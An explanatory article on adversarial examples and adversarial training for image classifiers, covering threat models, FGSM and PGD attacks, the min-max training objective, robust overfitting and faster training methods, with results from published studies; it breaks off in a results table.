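# Making deep-learning models resistant to adversarial inputs: the approaches of 2019

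## Adversarial inputs and how resistance is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classification, in which a deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable weights) takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. Work on deep networks grew rapidly from around 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a state-of-the-art network misclassify an image, and that the same altered image often caused errors in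 other networks trained on different data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although to a person it looks the same as the original. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

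In spring 2019 the press reported on two demonstrations with stickers. In March MIT Technology Review, in *How malevolent machine learning could derail AI* (2019), covered a talk by Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley. She showed a video in which a few stickers on a stop sign led a vision system to classify it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had described the underlying experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They designed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti, optimising the pattern over many photographs so that it would still work when distance, angle and light changed. The stickers caused the intended error in 100% of images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

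Those figures are for classifiers that the researchers built themselves and that received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must also find the sign in the scene, which is done by a different kind of network called a detector. Experiments in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) indicated that the detectors of the time withstood such signs, though Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to one popular detector, YOLO.

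The other demonstration did involve a commercial product. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes sticking a few small patches on the road at an intersection. The car's software mistook them for the continuation of a lane line and steered into the oncoming lane. Hiding a real lane line was much harder, and the lab judged the smallest set of patches that worked too conspicuous for a driver to miss. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-covered lines, which would explain both results, since a network that accepts fragments as a line will also accept fake fragments. Tesla replied, in a statement also quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, that the attack was unrealistic because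 a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

### Threat models and budgets

Whether a model resists attack depends on the attack, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, add the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, as when an intruder needs a face-recognition system to identify them as a specific employee. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness either cannot be falsified or can be falsified by anyone who alters an input so heavily that its true class changes.

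A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that access. The term sometimes refers to attackers who can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and sometimes to those who have only a general idea of what it does. Tencent's team made a black-box attack on another part of the Tesla, the network that switches on the wipers when it detects rain. They could not compute the network's gradients, so they generated 50 random noise patterns, fed each to the car, and moved the whole set step by step towards the patterns that had scored best. The network's rain score for a dry windscreen rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and people could hardly tell the two images apart. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the examples transfer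 to the target.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume a white-box attacker. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a replaceable key secret. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with partial knowledge, but the converse is false.

The permitted changes are usually small ones, and "small" needs a unit. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes to all the values in an image. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

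$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget, written ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may use. If an image has 3,072 values and the attacker moves every one by 8/255, about 0.031, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. If the attacker instead moves a single value by 0.5, both norms equal 0.5, which is less than a third of the earlier ℓ2 norm but about sixteen times the earlier ℓ∞ norm. The choice of norm matters because a model can resist one of these kinds of change and fail badly on the other.

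### Datasets, usual budgets and the two accuracies

Three collections of labelled images appear in nearly every paper. MNIST contains small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Each pixel has three colour values, which gives the 3,072 values in the example above. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest of the three.

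Each dataset has a customary budget. On MNIST it is 0.3 in ℓ∞, which is large but reasonable because almost all the pixels are black or white, and a person can still read the digit after changes of that size. It could not be much larger, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and on ImageNet it is 4/255 in ℓ∞. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, adopted these CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets from earlier work. Researchers were still reporting CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 in 2025.

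According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the customary budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows unrealistically strong changes. Simple detection algorithms flag the altered images almost every time, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of security in practice, but a weaker objection to using the benchmark for research. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls the whole set-up a "toy game" whose purpose is to get correct labels for images outside the dataset without a person having to label them. If a change is too small to alter the true class, the original label still applies. For that purpose, the budget should be as large as possible without altering the class, whether or not the changes are visible. Carlini and colleagues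 defend the game because a model that fails it would almost certainly fail against a real attacker too, although passing it does not show that a model would survive one.

Two numbers describe a model once the dataset and perturbation budget are fixed. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

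Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general (it is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer). Random sampling can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Researchers therefore run a stated attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. For some of these images, the attack may simply have missed a change that causes an error, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

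### FGSM and PGD

Both basic white-box attacks use the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. Ordinary software computes this gradient in one backward pass through the network.

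The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used for the panda, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here y is the correct label, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, where the entry is zero). Every value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

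Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny movements matter. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and the attacker pushes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours (150,528 values) and weights of size 0.01, a change of 0.007 per value shifts the sum by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts it by something like 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The attack takes little compute, and at a budget of 0.25 on MNIST it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

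One step is a crude search, however. The gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, and its direction may change before the step is complete. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In their notation, with the gradient taken at the current image, each step is

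$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection simply clips each pixel value separately.

One pixel value shows how this goes. Let it start at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255, so that it may range from about 0.469 to 0.531. The step size is 0.008. Suppose that the gradient at this pixel stays positive. The first three steps take the value to 0.508, 0.516 and 0.524. The fourth takes it to 0.532, just outside the range, and the projection returns it to 0.531. As long as the gradient stays positive, further steps end in the same place. If the sign flips, because other pixels have meanwhile changed and the network now responds differently to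 this one, the next step brings the value back to 0.523. FGSM would have gone straight to 0.531 and stopped there, with no chance of a correction. (Implementations also clip the result to between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image.)

Mądry and colleagues began each run of PGD at a random point inside the allowed set instead of at the original image. They used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and either 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. To test whether the starting point could make a large difference, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is experimental and does not rule out rare, much worse inputs that gradient steps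 do not reach.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD examples, also shows how much robust accuracy depends on the test. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. With the same weights and the same budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. When the attacker had to compute the 7-step examples on a separately trained copy and transfer them, robust accuracy was 64.2%. When that copy had been trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy, and reporting only this result would have made the problem look solved. Since 2020 the usual test has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, two of them refined versions of PGD.

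### The field in early 2019

By the start of 2019 most published defences had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two trained the network on attacked images. The stronger, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, while the other kept 15% at about half that budget. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that few defences had withstood attacks designed specifically against them. PGD training was the main exception.

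Researchers tried to improve on that figure in several ways. Many kept PGD training and tried to shorten its running time or reduce the accuracy it loses on clean inputs. Others enlarged the training set, often with unlabelled images. A group at MIT removed patterns that a small change can reverse from the training images. *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) presented this work as a possible path to far more robust models. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which yields a radius within which, with high statistical confidence, no change can alter the answer. Bounding methods calculate, layer by layer, limits on the outputs that any allowed change could produce, so they can prove a prediction safe without running an attack.

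## Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means attacking the network throughout its training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this soon after they discovered the problem, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. FGSM was fast enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version. Its error rate on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples.

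That test used the same attack as the training, and a network can learn to withstand only FGSM. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' larger FGSM-trained network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images, but 0.0% of PGD examples. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of altered images, and the network had overfitted to them.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues therefore defined the goal without reference to any particular attack. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

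$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution of images and labels, and S is again the set of allowed changes. The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the defender seeks the outer minimum. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change to that image can cause an error, whatever method the attacker uses.

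This guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss, and PGD may not find it. Silva and Najafirad (2020) point out in their survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, that adversarial training therefore uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it cannot rule out a harmful change that the attack missed. Methods that prove robustness use an upper bound instead.

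### An exact solution for linear models

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has a formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the smallest margin. A change of δᵢ to input i changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, this can cost the defender at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker achieves exactly that by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker do so for every input at once:

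$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

An image of CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by about 0.96. An image with a margin of 2 drops to 1.04 and is still classified correctly, but one with a margin of 0.5 drops to −0.46 and is misclassified. Shrinking all the weights does not help, because it shrinks the original margin in the same proportion.

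Moving weight from some pixels to others does help. If the two classes are equally common, a weight wᵢ of the right sign on one pixel raises the average margin by |wᵢ| times half the difference between the pixel's average values in the two classes, while the attack lowers it by ε|wᵢ|. Using a pixel whose averages differ by less than 2ε, or 16/255 here, therefore lowers the average margin under attack, even if it improves predictions on clean images. Training on the worst case discourages the classifier from using such pixels.

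Goodfellow and colleagues derived this worst-case training objective for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and compared it with the older practice of adding a penalty on Σ|wᵢ| to the loss. Adversarial training puts a similar penalty inside the loss, so its effect fades once the margins are large enough to withstand the attack. Their logistic regression model, trained in the ordinary way to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack with a budget of 0.25. Adversarial training can help a linear model only so much, because the model's score has the same slope everywhere and so cannot stay constant around each training image and still change between the classes. A deep network can do both, though nobody has a formula for its worst case.

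### One step of training

For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues replaced the formula with PGD. On CIFAR-10 one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each image against the current weights, projecting back into the allowed set after every step.
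4. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the attacked images.

Each weight update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Much of the research of 2019 tried to reduce this extra computation.

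It is not obvious that the fourth operation computes the right gradient. The attacked image depends on the weights: if they change, the worst image moves too, and the calculation ignores this movement. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at an altered image and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. If g is smooth in θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

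$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

Since δ* is already the attacker's best choice, the attacker gains little by choosing again after a tiny change in the weights, and that gain is negligible compared with the direct effect of the change. In the linear case, with δ held at its worst value, the derivative of the margin with respect to wᵢ is y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ), which matches the derivative of the exact formula wherever wᵢ is not zero.

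Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have no derivative at zero. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training practically never lands exactly on that point. PGD also finds only local maxima. They argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found. However, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), an attack that settles on the wrong point can yield a gradient of zero, which stalls training.

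Another problem arises when several changes tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient for any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher, a co-author, gives a very short one in a lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). Let the loss be θ·δ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst case is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and training lowers θ below 0, which raises |θ|. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

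Latorre and colleagues built a corrected method that combines many maximisers to find a direction in which the loss does fall. Networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training. But for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of each layer's outputs), plain PGD training still gave better results, which they said current theory could not explain. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. The flaw in the proof has so far had little effect in practice.

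### Why one attack per image was enough

The training step runs PGD once per image. The 100,000 restarts described earlier suggested that different starting points lead to similar losses, although the altered images had little in common. Two of them typically lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set, in directions nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two such images, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An attacker can therefore reach many separate images that are about equally harmful, and a single run of PGD finds one of them. Each image also gets a new random start whenever training returns to it, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a step.

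### Larger networks and the 2017 results

A robust classifier must give the correct label throughout a box around each image, so the boundary between classes has to bend around the boxes. This takes a more complex boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network. The smallest networks could classify ordinary digits accurately, but under PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell.

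On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider, at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
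| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under the strongest attack by only 2.1 points. The choice of training images had a far larger effect.

Results on MNIST were much better. At a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, 100 steps with 20 restarts. Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights and traced much of this robustness to the first layer. The network used only three of that layer's 32 filters, and each of those did little more than set every pixel below some threshold to zero. This removes small changes to dark pixels before they reach the later layers. It works for digits because nearly every pixel is black or white, but photographs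 have no such gap between values. The thresholds were not sufficient by themselves. When the researchers put the same features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### Full ImageNet

ImageNet has larger images and a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied PGD training to ImageNet and also changed the network's design. They had found that a barely visible change to the pixels produced strong activity throughout the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the intermediate layers compute, even in regions that showed nothing relevant.

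As a remedy, they added four "denoising blocks" to ResNet-152, a widely used 152-layer network. Each block replaces the value at every position in the grid with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. A small learned layer then processes the averages, and the block adds the result back to the original grid to preserve useful detail. The team trained the whole network only on attacked images, with 30 PGD steps per batch. Training ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

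The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 of 256 levels, four times the 4/255 customary today. The network with denoising blocks scored 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, against 27.9% for the best earlier result, and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Most of the gain came from the large-scale training, since the same network without the blocks scored 52.5% and 39.2%. Denoising therefore added a little over three points. Blocks with extra layers but no averaging did worse than the denoising blocks, which indicates that the larger network alone did not account for those points. Accuracy on unattacked images was 65.3% with the blocks and 62.3% without, compared with about 79% for either network after ordinary training.

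These scores look better than the CIFAR-10 results partly because the attack was weaker. It was targeted at a wrong label chosen at random. Pushing a photograph of a terrier towards "container ship" is much harder than pushing it towards another breed of dog, which an untargeted attacker would be free to do. The design also won a 2018 competition against 48 attackers who did not know the model. Their budget was twice as large, and an image counted only if the network classified every attacker's version of it correctly. The winning entry scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%.

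### Robust overfitting

Even after ordinary deep networks fit their training images perfectly, further training usually maintains or improves their accuracy on new images, so researchers train for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training instead reduced robust accuracy on test images, a pattern they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on attacked training images.

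The same decline occurred on four datasets and under both norms, but its size varied widely. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.9%. When Rice and colleagues continued to train a publicly released ImageNet model, its robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when the model performed best. TRADES, a 2019 method that weighs clean accuracy against robustness, had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, apparently well ahead of PGD training. That figure came from weights saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4%. They then tested PGD training with early stopping, using the same network and attack, and it reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually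 all the recent improvements on PGD training, the 2017 method. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing the best weights from one method with the final weights from another, after its performance had declined.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images is a form of cheating, since those images are supposed to be new. Rice and colleagues showed that it was also unnecessary. With a smaller network, they held back 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. The chosen checkpoint scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the one that did best on the test images. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a similar rule in 2014, when they noticed that the error on attacked validation images kept changing after the ordinary error had levelled off.

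No other single remedy did better than early stopping. With the same small network trained to the end, penalties on large weights gave robust accuracies of 44.8% and 47.0%, blanking out random patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. The exception was extra unlabelled images, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping. Larger networks scored higher both at their peak and at the end of training, but their accuracy still dropped between the two.

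Researchers still disagree about the cause. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, but a high cross-entropy does not always mean an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outputs. In the first, the correct class has probability 0.11, another class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct even though the loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss picks the first output and misses the error.

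Their alternative method runs a separate attack for each wrong class, maximising that class's lead over the correct one, and trains on the most successful result. In results from Cevher's lecture, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.7% at the best checkpoint and 45.4% at the last, while that of PGD training fell from 46.7% to 39.9%. The method almost removed the decline but did not raise the peak, and it needs nine attacks per image where PGD training needs one. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that, for well-separated classes and suitable budgets, infinitely many networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked data. The proof does not show that training will find one of these networks.

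### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard approach, and *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) calls it the leading defence. Current work still uses the min-max problem of 2017 and mostly changes the network, the training schedule and the number of attack steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four strong ImageNet models, all trained with three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255. Xie and colleagues had used 30 steps and a larger budget. Three of the four models are newer designs, including two transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another. Their developers trained these three for 300 passes through the data with AdamW, which adapts the update size for each weight. They also lowered the learning rate smoothly and altered the training images more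 heavily.

On a sample of 1,000 images, the oldest design, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million weights and a shorter training schedule, had a clean accuracy of 71.0% and a robust accuracy of 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million weights, reached 79.7% and 62.3%. The two models differ in size, design and training schedule, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

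Another change is to start from a model already trained on a vast collection of images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images from the web with their captions and can sort pictures into classes it never trained on. Researchers usually make it robust by training it further on attacked images with class labels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original task and matches attacked web images to their captions, using two PGD steps at 1/255, an eighth of the customary budget on CIFAR-10. Averaged over several datasets and three attacks, robust accuracy at that budget was 35.6%, or 38.4% with extra loss terms, significantly better than the usual method.

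Adversarial training may also have the side effect of making a network more useful for attacking other models. Awad and colleagues trained 36 networks and reported that the robust ones were better sources of such attacks. The CIFAR-10 results of 2017 had suggested the opposite. PGD examples computed on the wide PGD-trained network left an ordinary wide network with an accuracy of 79.7%, while examples from another ordinary copy reduced it to zero.

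## Cutting the cost of adversarial training

Seven-step PGD training is slow because every weight update takes eight forward and backward passes. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes, almost four days, against 780 minutes for ordinary training. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues used 30 attack steps, which multiplied the computation by about 31 and made such training impractical for most laboratories.

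Taking fewer attack steps during training reduces computation but makes the model less robust. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and got a robust accuracy of 47.0% with ten PGD steps, 43.9% with five and 39.2% with three. On MNIST, training with five steps instead of 40 cut robust accuracy from 96.6% to 42.4%.

### Free training

A backward pass works from the loss back towards the input, and it can deliver the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. PGD training uses only the image gradient from its first seven passes and only the weight gradient from the eighth. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients from every pass:

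1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Move each value of δ by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat from the second step until the batch has had m passes, then carry δ over to the next batch.

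With m = 8, a batch takes eight passes, as in seven-step PGD training, but the weights change eight times instead of once. Shafahi and colleagues therefore went through the dataset an eighth as often, so the total computation matched that of ordinary training. Their CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, about a percentage point lower than with PGD training, and its robust accuracy was 46.8%, a point higher. Reducing m to 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.5% but lowered robust accuracy to 33.9%.

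On ImageNet, free training took about two days to train a ResNet-50 on one workstation with four graphics processors. The model kept 43.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255. At 4/255, free training reached 31.9%, while two-step PGD training reached 36.4% but took 3.5 times as long.

The fifth step is odd because it starts the attack on new images from a perturbation made for different ones. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (December 2019) instead saves perturbations and reuses them in the next pass through the dataset. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, also let weights and perturbations evolve together throughout training. They proved that their method converges, but only when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation,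 a condition that deep networks do not meet.

### YOPO

Zhang and colleagues made the attack steps themselves cheaper. Let f₀ be the network's first layer and η the perturbation. By the chain rule, the image gradient is the product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\eta \ell = p \cdot \nabla_\eta f_0(x+\eta)$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, while the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO ("you only propagate once") computes p and holds it fixed for n attack steps. It runs this cycle m times. YOPO-5-3 (m = 5, n = 3) takes 15 attack steps with five full passes. It adds up the weight gradients at the five resulting perturbations and updates the weights once.

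Zhang and colleagues derived the method by treating adversarial training as an optimal control problem, in which the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer's weights. Holding p fixed is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the image changes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, the n steps taken with p fixed all point the same way and amount to one longer step.

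YOPO-5-3 trained a wide network in 476 minutes, compared with 2,713 minutes for ten-step PGD, and achieved slightly higher robust accuracy. Part of the saving came from needing fewer passes through the dataset. Free training took 667 minutes on the same network. Zhang and colleagues note that free training is nearly the same algorithm as YOPO with n = 1, except that it updates the weights after every pass through the network. When Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's network and batch size, free training reached 48.03% robust accuracy and YOPO 47.98%, so the two methods differ mainly in speed.

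### One step from a random start

Free training takes full-sized FGSM steps, but its networks resist PGD, unlike networks trained on ordinary FGSM examples. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the reason was its non-zero starting point. They tested a simpler method that, for each batch, draws every value of δ at random between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step of size α, clips the result to the budget, and updates the weights on the altered images. This needs two passes, one for the attack and one for the update.

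On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, one-step training with a step of 8/255 gave a robust accuracy of 0.0% when it started from zero and 44.0% when it started from a random point. Increasing the step to 10/255 with a random start raised the accuracy to 46.1%. To check that these results were not an artefact of the attack, Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks and used integer programming to compute their exact robustness at a budget of 0.1. Robust accuracy was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

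They also borrowed two techniques from a competition to speed up ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and arithmetic at half the usual precision. One-step training then reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. The original PGD code took nearly 5,000 minutes, but it used a different network and a far longer schedule, so this is not a fair comparison. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training a little under three times faster.

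The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Times are comparable only within a study, because hardware and networks differ. Wong and colleagues also tested against a stronger attack, with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts instead of 20 steps.

| Study | Training method | Full passes per weight update | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Ordinary | 1 | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
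| | PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| | Free, m = 8 | 1 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
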